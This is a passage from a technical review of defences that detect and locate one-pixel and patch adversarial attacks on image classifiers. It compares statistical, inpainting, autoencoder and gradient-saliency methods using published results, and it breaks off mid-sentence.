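The image-only method's accuracy at detecting one-pixel attacks fell to 88.67% on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images and to about 80% on handwritten digits. Digit images consist mostly of very dark and very light pixels, so an extra white pixel is not an unusual colour. The best threshold also varied with the attack, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. Against JSMA, the F1 score for identifying the changed pixels was 88.23% with up to 1% of the image changed and 83.64% with up to 5%.

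The method is fast, taking 0.056 seconds per colour image on a desktop processor. It can also check training images before anyone trains a network on them, which no gradient method can do.

### Repairing the odd pixels

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same weakness of sparse attacks to repair images. An attacker who can change only a few pixels tends to change them a lot, and the changed pixels tend to be scattered. The method masks suspicious pixels and fills them in from their surroundings (inpainting).

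The program works on each colour channel separately, with values from 0 to 1. It builds a mask of extreme values, which are those below a lower limit, such as 0.1, or above an upper limit, such as 0.7. Very bright pixels are common in skies, so a high value counts only if at least one of the other two channels is no higher than 0.7. The program then removes large connected regions from the mask, because a sparse attack is unlikely to produce them. If an attack changes a pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96), the blue value is extreme, and the program repaints the pixel's blue channel.

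Zuo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 successful attacks from each of two methods that can change several pixels. The repair restored the correct label for 96.1% of the JSMA images and 87.3% of the images from CW-L0, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to change as few pixels as possible. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored the correct label for 85.3% and 79.8%, respectively. The repair's advantage may be slightly overstated, because Zuo and colleagues tried nine combinations of limits on the test images and highlighted the best one for each attack.

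The best limits also differed between attacks. Against JSMA, the best lower limit was zero, so the program never marked a pixel for being too dark. Raising that limit to 0.2 reduced the share of repaired labels from 96.1% to 77.3%, probably because the program then repainted many naturally dark pixels.

These percentages measure restoration. Zuo and colleagues don't report how often the mask of suspect pixels contained the changed ones, or how many unchanged pixels it included. The mask would also miss a changed pixel with a moderate colour, such as a mid-grey dot on a dark background, but Esipov's comparison with neighbouring pixels could still detect it.

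To detect attacked images, Zuo and colleagues trained a second network that doesn't need access to the classifier the attacker targeted. It is a Siamese network, which passes each image and its repaired version through identical copies of the same layers and measures how far apart the results are. It detected 99.7% of the JSMA images with no false alarms among 1,000 clean images, and 97.1% of the CW-L0 images with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. Training required 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images for each attack, but a detector trained on one attack also detected the other, with detection rates of 98.7% and 99.4%.

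### Comparing an image with a reconstruction

A defender can also learn what normal images look like and search for anything that doesn't match. Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, did this for 64-by-64-pixel microscope images of breast cancer tissue. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short description, here 500 numbers instead of 12,288, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from it. The description is too short to store every pixel, so the networks rely on patterns that the training images share. A stray yellow dot fits none of these patterns, so it disappears from the reconstruction.

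The detector measures how much the image $x$ differs from its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the Minkowski distance:

$$D(x, \hat{x}) = \Big( \sum_i |x_i - \hat{x}_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, this is ordinary distance. Alatalo and colleagues chose $p = 7$, which gives far more weight to large errors. Suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.02 almost everywhere and by 0.5 in all three channels of one pixel. With $p = 2$, that pixel contributes 13% of the sum, because thousands of tiny errors outweigh it. With $p = 7$, it contributes more than 99.99%.

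The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 attacked images, or 94.2%. Only 322 of the attacks had changed the classifier's decision, and the detector caught all of them. For the same experiment, Esipov reports 99% and Morshed and colleagues report 100%, which is correct only for the successful attacks. Alatalo and colleagues' table of test results includes only attacked images, so it doesn't show how many clean images the detector would flag.

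The autoencoder was used only for detection, but it could probably locate the modified pixel too. In the examples inspected, its reconstruction never contained the attacker's change, so the pixel with the largest reconstruction error would be a natural candidate. The accuracy of this method was not measured.

Tissue images are also an easy case because their colours are very uniform. Morshed and colleagues report that the attackers' pixels were typically yellow, white or black. When Alatalo and colleagues gave the autoencoder pictures of cats, it reproduced the shapes fairly well but got the colours badly wrong. It would therefore raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of images, so a defender would need training images from the same source as the suspect ones.

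### Do gradients earn their extra access?

The table lists the methods from most to least access.

| Method | Access needed | Output | Cost per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detection | Weights, structure, clean images | One pixel | Depends on how one reads the algorithm | Found the pixel in 9.1% of images |
| Gradient map | Weights, structure | Ranking of pixels | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Not tested alongside trigger detection |
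| Detector on activations (ADNet) | Activations, attacked training images | Attacked or clean | 1 run plus the detector | Reported as effective on three image collections |
| Detector on outputs (OPA2D) | Outputs, attacked training images | Attacked or clean | 1 run plus the detector | 36.67% to 100%, depending on the network |
| Pixel replacement | Outputs | Ranking of pixels | 1,024 runs for a 32 by 32 image | Not tested alongside trigger detection |
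| Candidate detection | Outputs | Five pixels | Up to 400,000 runs | Included the pixel in 24.7% of images on average |
| Variational autoencoder | Image, clean training images | Attacked or clean | 1 pass through the autoencoder | Flagged 94.2% of attacked tissue images |
| Mask and inpainting | Image | Repaired image | No runs of the classifier | Restored 87.3% or 96.1% of labels, for attacks on several pixels |
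| Statistical outliers | Image | Attacked or clean, and one pixel | 0.056 seconds | 94.3% accuracy at detection, found the pixel in about 98% of images |

Based on these results, a defender has little reason to ask for the classifier's weights when dealing with ordinary one-pixel attacks on small colour photographs. The method with the highest localisation rate uses only the image. Esipov's experiment is also close to a baseline missing from the trigger detection paper, which is to pick the pixel that differs most from its neighbours. Trigger detection would have to be tested on the same images to settle the matter, but it is now up to advocates of gradient methods to show that gradients help.

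Access to the classifier's outputs would still help, because an image can contain an odd pixel for reasons other than an attack, such as a camera fault. The defender could use the statistical method to find a suspect pixel, replace it with the average of its neighbours and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the classification depended on that pixel, which is good evidence of an attack.

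This check could remove most of the false alarms. Zuo and colleagues found that their inpainting, which can repaint many pixels at once, changed the label of only 4.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If the same share applied to the 567 clean images flagged in the earlier example, about 25 would remain, alongside roughly 90 attacked ones. More clean images could remain, since the labels of those with an odd pixel may change unusually easily. Even so, one extra run per flagged image would rule out many of the false alarms for which a defender might otherwise want gradients.

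Gradients could become more useful if attackers choose less conspicuous colours. The standard attack does not reward small colour changes, so the modified pixel stands out clearly. Morshed and colleagues report that the attack included in OPA2D reduces the colour distance by 20%. Reducing the average changes that Su and colleagues measured by that much would still leave them at 98 to 116 steps on the 255-step scale, and a statistical method could probably still detect most of them. An attacker who kept the new colour within the normal range of the surrounding pixels would be much harder to catch that way, but would have fewer changes to choose from and would presumably succeed less often. Against such an attacker, the defender would need to know how strongly each pixel affects the decision, and gradients can estimate that for every pixel at once with less computation than other methods.

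## When does the gradient point to the modified pixel, and when does it point elsewhere?

A gradient map finds the modified pixel only if that pixel ranks above every other pixel in the attacked image. Its rank depends on which label's output the defender differentiates, how the attacker chose the pixel, what the picture shows and how the network works. Nobody appears to have measured how often the map finds the pixel while varying these conditions one at a time. Most of the evidence comes instead from studies of where one-pixel attacks succeed and how they change saliency maps.

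### The map for the wrong label

Kotyan and Vargas compared saliency maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after an attack on a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. They used Su and colleagues' attack but don't say how many pixels it changed. In the maps for the wrong label, the high values moved to the area around the changed pixels, while the maps for the true label hardly changed.

A defender who differentiates only the original label's output would therefore get a gradient map that mostly reflects the original photograph and shows little trace of the attack. Differentiating the target label's output or the margin is a better choice.

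The evidence for this is thin. Each figure shows three images with changed pixels, and Kotyan and Vargas judged the shift by eye. They didn't rank the pixels or count how often a changed one came first. Even when the values around a changed pixel are high, one of its neighbours could have the highest value.

Kotyan and Vargas made their maps with guided backpropagation instead of plain gradients. This method sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the output to the image. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, each with a weight of 1, and the output is three times the first unit minus three times the second. The two paths cancel, so the plain gradient is zero and brightening the pixel has no effect. Guided backpropagation discards the negative path and gives the pixel a score of 3. Repeating the experiment with plain gradients might show a weaker shift.

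Kotyan and Vargas also tried Grad-CAM, a coarser map that weights the activations of a late convolutional layer by their gradients. The high values gathered at the changed pixels in some images and moved away from them in others. Sometimes one label's map moved away from a pixel while another label's map concentrated on it. Grad-CAM is also too coarse to identify a single pixel. If the layer has 8 by 8 positions, each one covers a 4 by 4 block of pixels in a 32 by 32 image.

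A defender might be able to use the stability of the true label's map by computing the runner-up label's map on the attacked image and subtracting it from the target label's map. This should remove the areas that are sensitive for both labels. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it could fail badly. A pixel with a slope of 2 for the target label and -2 for the original label has a large margin slope of 4, but its two saliency values are equal and would cancel.

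### Do gradient maps register an attack at all?

*Model-based Saliency for the Detection of Adversarial Examples* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that gradient-based saliency misses the shift an attack causes. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018), however, reports good results for a detector that uses saliency.

The kind of attack probably explains part of the disagreement. Kotyan and Vargas also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient in small steps and slightly changes pixels all over the image. The saliency then spread out around the object instead of moving somewhere new, for both the true and the wrong label. A slightly blurrier map is hard to recognise as a sign of attack without the original image for comparison. A one-pixel attack puts the whole change in one place, so its effect on the map may be easier to see.

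The kind of map matters too. Plain gradients fluctuate a lot from pixel to pixel, and this noise could hide a shift that guided backpropagation makes visible.

Neither detection result includes a localisation rate. A detector can use any consistent difference between the maps of clean and attacked images, even if the highest value is far from the changed pixel.

### How many pixels would have worked?

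Even a good map of the classifier's weak spots can't single out the attacker's pixel if the attacker had many to choose from. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, counted the critical pixels in an image, those that an attacker could change to flip the label. The standard search is bad at this because its guesses converge on one spot. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided each guess's score $F_i$ by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

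$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \text{sh}(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{4}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between guesses $i$ and $j$. A guess with no others within four pixels keeps its full score, while two guesses at the same pixel each keep half of theirs. This spreads the search over the whole picture.

They ran it on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images per network, counting any wrong label as a success. For comparison, they ran the standard attack ten times on each image and counted how many different pixels it found.

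| Network | Images with a critical pixel | Critical pixels per such image | Different pixels found by ten standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 28.4% | 37.3 | 1.3 |
| Network in Network | 32.6% | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| VGG16 | 60.2% | 41.7 | 2.7 |

The counts of critical pixels are minimums, because the search can miss some. An older experiment by Vargas and Su gives a similar figure. They took successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 images and applied the same colour change to a random pixel of the original image. The change still flipped the label in 3.1% of cases on a ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so these rates correspond to an average of about 32 and 50 pixels per image where the change would flip the label.

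For an attack aimed at one particular label, Zhao and colleagues found 20.6 critical pixels per vulnerable image on VGG16. If an attacker picked one of 20 such pixels at random, a defender who could identify all 20 but not which one was modified would guess right 5% of the time. Trigger detection's 9.1% on the same network design is just under twice that. The comparison is rough because the number of critical pixels varies between images and the two VGG16 networks had different accuracies. But it suggests that a low localisation rate doesn't necessarily mean a method ranks pixels badly by sensitivity.

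The choice of target label changes which pixels are critical. Of the positions that Zhao and colleagues found, only 2% to 3% could lead to more than one wrong label, so a gradient for the wrong target would tend to point to the wrong pixels.

Critical pixels also differ between networks. When two networks were both vulnerable on the same image, their critical pixels overlapped by only 5% to 8%. This is good evidence that a defender needs the gradients of the exact network under attack.

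### When does the attacker stop searching?

However, the last column of the table shows that ten runs of the standard attack on ResNet18 found only 1.3 different critical pixels per vulnerable image on average, out of about 37. According to Zhao and colleagues, the search converges on the changes that damage the classification most. If attacks always did this, the most influential pixel would often be the modified one, as trigger detection assumes.

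However, these attacks seem to have run for all their rounds. Each took about 9% less time than Zhao and colleagues' own 100-round search on all three networks, although the success rate ranged from 27% to 58%. If the attack had stopped at the first success, it should have been much faster on the network where it succeeded most often.

Stopping early gives a different result. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ended the search as soon as the label changed. Successful attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks took an average of 1.4 to 1.6 rounds, so the chosen pixel was the best of the first few hundred guesses, which had started at positions spread over the image.

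Gradients should therefore locate the modified pixel more reliably after a long search by the attacker than after a short one. This is an inference, because nobody has compared localisation rates for the two. Short searches are also a practical problem, because attackers have good reason to stop once the attack has worked. Every extra round takes hundreds more queries to the classifier.

Newer attacks may be easier to trace because they use gradients, which makes them more likely to choose a pixel with a large gradient. Morshed and colleagues describe OPA4HR, an attack for high-resolution images that estimates gradients from small differences in the classifier's outputs and needs about half as many queries. RISOPA combines gradient ascent with an evolutionary search. Saturation can still hide the modified pixel from the defender.

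### The pixels next door

Vargas and Su also applied the colour change from each successful attack (2,934 on LeNet and 1,638 on the ResNet) to one of the eight pixels next to the original one.

| Network | Success at the attacked pixel's neighbour | Success at a random pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The attack was seven to ten times as likely to succeed at a neighbour of the modified pixel as at a random pixel. On average, it would have succeeded with the same colour at between two and three of the eight neighbours.

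The reason lies in how a convolutional network reads an image. Each unit in the first layer looks at a small square of pixels, its receptive field, and computes a weighted sum. If the squares are 3 by 3, every pixel away from the border belongs to nine of them. A pixel and the one beside it share six of those nine squares, and diagonal neighbours share four. For a single filter with weights $w_u$, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

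$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{u} w_u\, \delta_{p-u}$$

where $u$ runs over the nine positions in the square and $\delta_q$ is the derivative of the margin with respect to the unit centred at $q$. The gradient at the next pixel uses mostly the same $\delta$ values, multiplied by different weights. If one of the shared units has a strong influence on the margin, it can raise the gradient at several adjacent pixels. The filter's weights then decide which of them comes first, and that has nothing to do with which one the attacker changed.

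Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields rather than single pixels. They overstate this when they write that a convolution gives the same result for nearby positions, because the weights within its kernel differ. In their own test, the attack failed on more than two-thirds of the neighbouring pixels.

This supports counting near misses as well as exact hits, since a method that selects a neighbouring pixel has usually found the same weak spot. If a guess may be up to $r$ pixels off both horizontally and vertically, a random guess in a 32 by 32 image succeeds with probability $(2r+1)^2/1024$, or 2.4% for $r=2$, unless the modified pixel is near the border.

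Only two or three of the roughly 32 pixels that would have worked on the ResNet were adjacent to the one the attacker modified.

### Strong disturbances that don't change the label

A single changed pixel can affect activations throughout a network. Vargas and Su traced this with propagation maps, which compare the activations for the original and the altered image layer by layer. If $F_{l,k}$ is the grid of activations that filter $k$ produces in layer $l$ for the original image, and $F'_{l,k}$ is the grid for the altered one, the map for that layer is

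$$P_l = \max_k \left(F_{l,k} - F'_{l,k}\right)$$

at each position. (The published formula has no absolute value, so it counts falls in activation and treats rises as negative.) In a successful attack on a ResNet, the disturbance began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

Failed attacks can spread as far through the network as successful ones, so such a large effect does not reliably identify the attacker's pixel. Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to positions where the attack no longer worked. In one image, the disturbance faded almost completely before the last layer. In a second, it was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the classifier's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the label did not change. In a third, it also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

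On average, the 318 successful and 682 failed attacks differed little in strength. They differed most clearly in position, with the failed changes tending to lie further from the centre of the picture.

The third image is the most telling, because it separates the size of a disturbance from its effect on the decision. To first order, the change in the margin is

$$m(x') - m(x) \approx \sum_a \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

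where $a$ and $a'$ are the activations in one layer before and after the change. A unit whose activation rises by 10 contributes nothing if the margin's slope with respect to it is zero. A unit that rises by 1 contributes 2 if the slope is 2. Large contributions can also cancel each other.

This favours gradients, because a method that detects only large internal disturbances could not distinguish successful changes from harmless ones, whereas the gradient of the margin weights each disturbance by its effect on the decision. But this weighting holds only for small changes, and a one-pixel attack changes the pixel by a large amount.

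### Areas that were already sensitive

In *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps*, Wang, Sun and Wang (2020) used 800 CIFAR-10 images and plotted the positions of successful attacks. The positions grouped into regions, and areas that had high saliency before the image was altered were easier to attack. Morshed and colleagues give a figure of 79.3% for high-saliency areas in this study but no matching figure for the rest of the picture, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was.

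Wang, Chen and colleagues measured something similar by dividing each image into the object and its background. They attacked the same images three times, once allowing a change anywhere, once only on the object, and once only in the background. The table gives the share of images in which changing one pixel produced any wrong label.

| Images and network | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
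|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all convolutional network | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Confining the attacker to the object made little difference to the success rate, but confining them to the background cut it by roughly 40% to 70%. The ImageNet figures come from only 420 images per network, so the last entry represents four images. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't give the average sizes of the two areas, so we can't tell from the table how vulnerable each area is per pixel.

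About 40% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images had a critical pixel on the object and another in the background, assuming the unrestricted search found every vulnerable image that a restricted search could find. Even a metric that accepts near misses would count those two pixels as different answers.

The background matters more in the results of Zhao and colleagues. Between 61% and 67% of their vulnerable images had a critical pixel in the background, and 29% to 40% of all critical pixels were there. They also compared the critical areas by eye with maps from Grad-CAM and Full-Grad, which combines gradients from all the layers of a network, and saw clear differences. Neither method is a plain input gradient.

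The two sets of results are reasonably consistent, since the object contains most of the critical pixels but far from all of them. A defender can therefore make two kinds of error. If the attacker changed a pixel on the object, a high score there may reflect the object's importance, and many unchanged pixels around it will also score high. If the attacker changed a pixel in the sky, pixels on the object may score higher.

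The second error may matter for the trigger detection experiment if many of its attacked images showed ships, which seems possible. Zhao and colleagues found that changes in the background often turned ships into planes. In a sample of 100 training pictures of ships, 62 contained sky and 90 contained sea. Many of the modified pixels could therefore have been in the sky or sea, where a map that highlights the ship would have missed them.

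### Extreme colours

The pixels that attackers chose in the tissue images described earlier were typically yellow, white or black. Such extreme colours increase the pixel's score under gradient times difference, because they are far from almost any reference value that a defender might choose. They don't increase gradient magnitude in this way, and they reduce it if the pixel has moved into a range where the output has levelled off.

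*AESOP* provides some evidence on how far attacks move past the point where the label flips. In its exhaustive search of digit images, about 99% of the attacks worked over at least five consecutive grey values, and many worked over much longer ranges. The paper suggests that an attack succeeds once the value passes a threshold.

An attacker's pixel can therefore end up far past its threshold, where saturation may make its gradient too small to identify it. The search recorded labels but not gradients, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

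### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled attacked images to a network's training data to make the network harder to fool. It also changes the gradient, and the resulting saliency maps have fewer large values. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues studied why in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026).

The standard form of this training uses attacks that may shift every input number by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. If $f$ is the classifier's output, the attacker does the most damage by moving each number in the harmful direction. To first order, the output then changes by

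$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

To resist such attacks, the network has to keep the sum of its absolute slopes small. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to push many entries to zero while leaving a few large ones. Lunk and colleagues studied networks with two layers of weights, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and vanishing $\varepsilon$. They proved that, among the classifiers with the lowest possible error, training selects one that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of the network's complexity.

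They also tested larger networks, training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and examining existing ResNet50 models for ImageNet. Stronger adversarial training gave sparser gradients in both cases. One of their measures was the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, which would rise even if all the slopes shrank equally and the ranking stayed the same. Another measure, Hoyer sparsity, doesn't have this problem. For a gradient $g$ with $n$ entries it is

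$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\|g\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero, and multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has no effect. It rose with adversarial training as well. Training against attacks that limit the total length of the change, instead of the change to each number, did not raise it.

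Adversarial training might help localisation, because a sparser map has fewer high-scoring pixels that could be mistaken for the modified one. Lunk and colleagues didn't test this, and as of late 2026 nobody else appears to have either.

There is reason to expect adversarial training to help somewhat. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on two adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, one trained on PGD attacks and the other with TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

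| Training of ResNet18 | Images with a critical pixel | Critical pixels per such image | Share of critical pixels in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.4% | 37.3 | 29.2% |
| PGD | 14.0% | 29.0 | 49.2% |
| TRADES | 9.7% | 17.8 | 53.6% |

With TRADES, the attacker had half as many pixels to choose from as with the standard network. A defender who could identify all of these pixels but had to guess at random which one was modified would be right about 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the standard network.

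The last column is less encouraging because adversarial training seems to have removed critical pixels mainly from the object, leaving about half of the remaining ones in the background. Earlier work that Lunk and colleagues cite found that the sparser maps concentrate more on the shapes and outlines of objects. If both findings apply to the same network, the highest gradients and the critical pixels could move further apart, and a clearer map would then point to the wrong place more often.

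One could settle this with a simple experiment that attacks both a standard network and an adversarially trained one, and records the rank of the modified pixel in each gradient map. The main difficulty would be collecting enough successful attacks on the adversarially trained network.

### Larger images and vision transformers

In a larger image, more untouched pixels can have a higher gradient than the modified one. If noise gives 0.1% of them a higher gradient, about 50 pixels will rank above the modified one in a 224 by 224 image, compared with about one in a CIFAR-10 image.

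The number of critical pixels doesn't seem to grow in the same way. On ImageNet pictures of that size, Zhao and colleagues found an average of 28.5 critical pixels per vulnerable image on AlexNet and 21.6 on ResNet50. That is fewer than on CIFAR-10, and about 0.05% of the image instead of about 4%. But their search probably missed more of them, because it used only four times as many guesses (800 instead of 200) on images with 49 times as many pixels.

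If the low counts are roughly right, a large image offers the attacker no more choice than a small one. The defender's difficulty would come mostly from noise in the gradient, which averaging might reduce. No one seems to have published a test of gradient localisation on high-resolution one-pixel attacks. There may also be few targeted attacks to trace. In thousands of attempts, Zhao and colleagues managed only 4 on AlexNet and 14 on ResNet50, all between closely related labels, such as two breeds of dog or two kinds of ship.

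Without standard measurements of one-pixel attacks on vision transformers, any expectation has to come from their design. The neighbour effect should look different in them. A typical transformer turns each patch of the image, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers by multiplying every pixel by its own set of weights. For one colour channel, the gradient at pixel $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_p} = \sum_d E_{d,p}\, \delta_d$$

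where $E_{d,p}$ is the weight that links pixel $p$ to the $d$-th number in the list, and $\delta_d$ is the margin's derivative with respect to that number. All 256 pixels in a patch share the same $\delta$ values, even those in opposite corners. Two adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border share none.

A gradient map might therefore identify the right patch more reliably than the right pixel, and a near miss could be as far from the modified pixel as the patch is wide. A pixel's position within its patch would also affect its score regardless of what the attacker did, which fits Deng and Zhou's observation that transformers were more sensitive at the centres of patches than at the edges. If so, counting hits within one pixel would be the wrong measure for a transformer, and the share of images in which the method identifies the correct patch would be more informative.

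### Which conditions help?

Only the first condition in the table is based on saliency maps of images with a few changed pixels. The others are based on measurements of the attack or the network, so their effect on localisation is an inference.

| Condition | What researchers measured | Likely effect on localisation | Status of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the target label instead of the original one | Saliency moved to the changed pixels only for the wrong label (Kotyan and Vargas) | Helps | Observed by eye in a few images |
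| Long search by the attacker | Ten attacks found 1.3 to 2.7 different pixels (Zhao and colleagues) | Helps | Inferred |
| Search that stops at the first success | Successful attacks took 1.4 to 1.6 rounds on CIFAR-10 (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Hurts | Inferred |
| Neighbours with the same weakness | The same change worked on 31% to 33% of adjacent pixels (Vargas and Su) | Hurts exact hits, matters less for near misses | Inferred |
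| Object with high saliency | Attacks succeeded more often on the object than in the background (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Hurts, because unchanged pixels also score highly | Inferred |
| Extreme colour | Attacks on digits worked over long ranges of grey values (*AESOP*) | Helps gradient times difference, can hurt gradient magnitude | Inferred |
| Adversarial training | Sparser gradients (Lunk and colleagues), fewer critical pixels but a larger share in the background (Zhao and colleagues) | Unclear | Untested |
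| Larger image | No more critical pixels than in small images (Zhao and colleagues) | Hurts, because more pixels compete for first place | Inferred |
| Vision transformer | No standard measurements of one-pixel attacks (Morshed and colleagues) | May favour finding the patch over finding the pixel | Inferred from the design |

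## Do gradients locate larger modified regions, even against an attacker who expects it?

Gradients locate larger modified regions well, provided the attacker doesn't know that the defender is using them. Most of the evidence comes from patches, which are connected regions where the attacker can set every pixel freely. An attacker can print a patch as a sticker and put it on a road sign, so patches are a more practical threat than single pixels. In most of these experiments, patches cover 2% to 10% of the image, which is about 1,000 to 5,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

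### Why a patch is easier to find than a pixel

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) observed that the saliency map of a patched image usually has a very dense cluster at the patch, because that small area almost entirely determines the label. In an ordinary photograph, the influential pixels are more spread out.

Averaging the map over small neighbourhoods makes use of this difference. Suppose the saliency of untouched pixels fluctuates independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over a window of $n$ pixels then fluctuates by only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A patch that fills the window and raises every pixel's saliency by $\mu$ also raises the average by $\mu$, but a single pixel raised by $h$ adds only $h/n$. Relative to the noise, they stand out by

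$$\text{patch: } \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{single pixel: } \frac{h/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\frac{h}{\sigma}$$

Averaging over a 5 by 5 window makes the patch stand out five times as clearly, and the single pixel only a fifth as clearly. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring pixels have related gradients.

For example, a map might have a background value of 1, a patch of 3s and one untouched pixel at 10. The untouched pixel ranks first in the raw map. Averaging over 5 by 5 windows gives its neighbourhood a score of 1.36 and the middle of the patch a score of 3.

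### Masking the densest part of the map

Hayes's defence starts with a guided-backpropagation map for the predicted label and keeps the pixels above a saliency threshold. It closes small gaps between them so neighbouring pixels merge into regions. Then it discards regions smaller than a minimum area, blacks out the rest and classifies the image again.

Hayes tested this with VGG-19 on 400 ImageNet photographs. The main attack, LaVAN, designs a patch for one image and one position. The targeted form ran until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label a probability of at least 90%, and the untargeted form ran only until the classifier chose any wrong label. The table shows how often the defence restored the original label. Its last column gives the results for a defender who already knows the patch's location.

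| Share of image covered | Targeted attack, location from the map | Untargeted attack, location from the map | Untargeted attack, location known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 67.2% | 30.1% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 68.5% |

The map worked about as well as knowing the location against small patches from the targeted attack, but much worse against the untargeted attack. The defender who knew the location also filled the gap from its surroundings instead of blacking it out. This can't explain much of the difference at 2%, because blacking out was enough there for nearly all the targeted patches. Hayes's explanation is that the defence needs a strong gradient signal, and an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may not produce one. Many one-pixel attacks also stop at that point.

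The defence also reduced VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. Hayes describes this as misclassifying 12% of clean images, which matches the share of previously correct classifications that the network lost.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran the defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with another network, Inception v3. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.61% to 52.77%. They point out that the map of a clean image marks the real object, so the defence blacks out the part the classifier relies on. With a patch covering 2% of the image, accuracy was 67.70%, about 15 points higher than on clean images. They had placed the patches near the border, where masking them rarely hid the object.

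### Moving the suspect region to another picture

Every saliency map has a highest point, even when the image contains no patch, so the defender needs a way to tell a patch from a real object. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) proposes pasting the suspect region into another photograph and checking whether it changes the label there too.

The Jujutsu method first computes a SmoothGrad map, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It then replaces each value in the map with the average over a 51-pixel-wide window around it, and draws a box around the highest point. Without this second averaging, a single high value on the real object could place the box there instead of on the patch. The box covers about 20% of the image.

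Jujutsu then copies the contents of the box into the least salient part of two unrelated photographs. It is designed for universal patches, which attackers train to produce the same wrong label on any image, so it treats the suspect image as attacked if both photographs now get that image's label. A generative network then fills in some or all of the box in the suspect image, and the classifier labels the result. If the label stays the same, Jujutsu no longer treats the image as attacked.

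Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu against patches covering 5% to 7% of the image on four image collections. Before the repair stage, it detected 95.9% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.3% of clean ones. Refilling the whole box lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.7%, and the classifier then labelled 79.7% of the attacked images correctly.

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the first stage wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of clean images. These false alarms were again related to real objects. For example, if the box contains a whole small bird, the bird can also determine the label of the new photograph. There were no false alarms on a collection of faces, where the box contains only part of a face.

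These detection rates are good indirect evidence that the box was in the right place, because the moved region can hardly make the classifier output the attacker's label unless it includes most of the patch. The task is also much easier than finding a single pixel. On a 224 by 224 image, a box of this size placed at random would completely cover a 5% to 7% patch about 6% to 9% of the time.

### Comparing video frames

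A driving system has a recent view of nearly the same scene, which the defender of a single photograph lacks. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) uses this view to defend against patches that stop a detector from recognising cars and other objects. Its defence, ADAV, compares the detector's output for the current frame with its output half a second earlier, and leaves the frame unchanged if the mean squared difference between them is small.

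If the difference is large, ADAV computes how much each pixel contributes to it with guided backpropagation. It adds up the gradients in overlapping boxes of 20 by 20 pixels to give each box a suspicion score. The threshold $T$ adapts to the frame:

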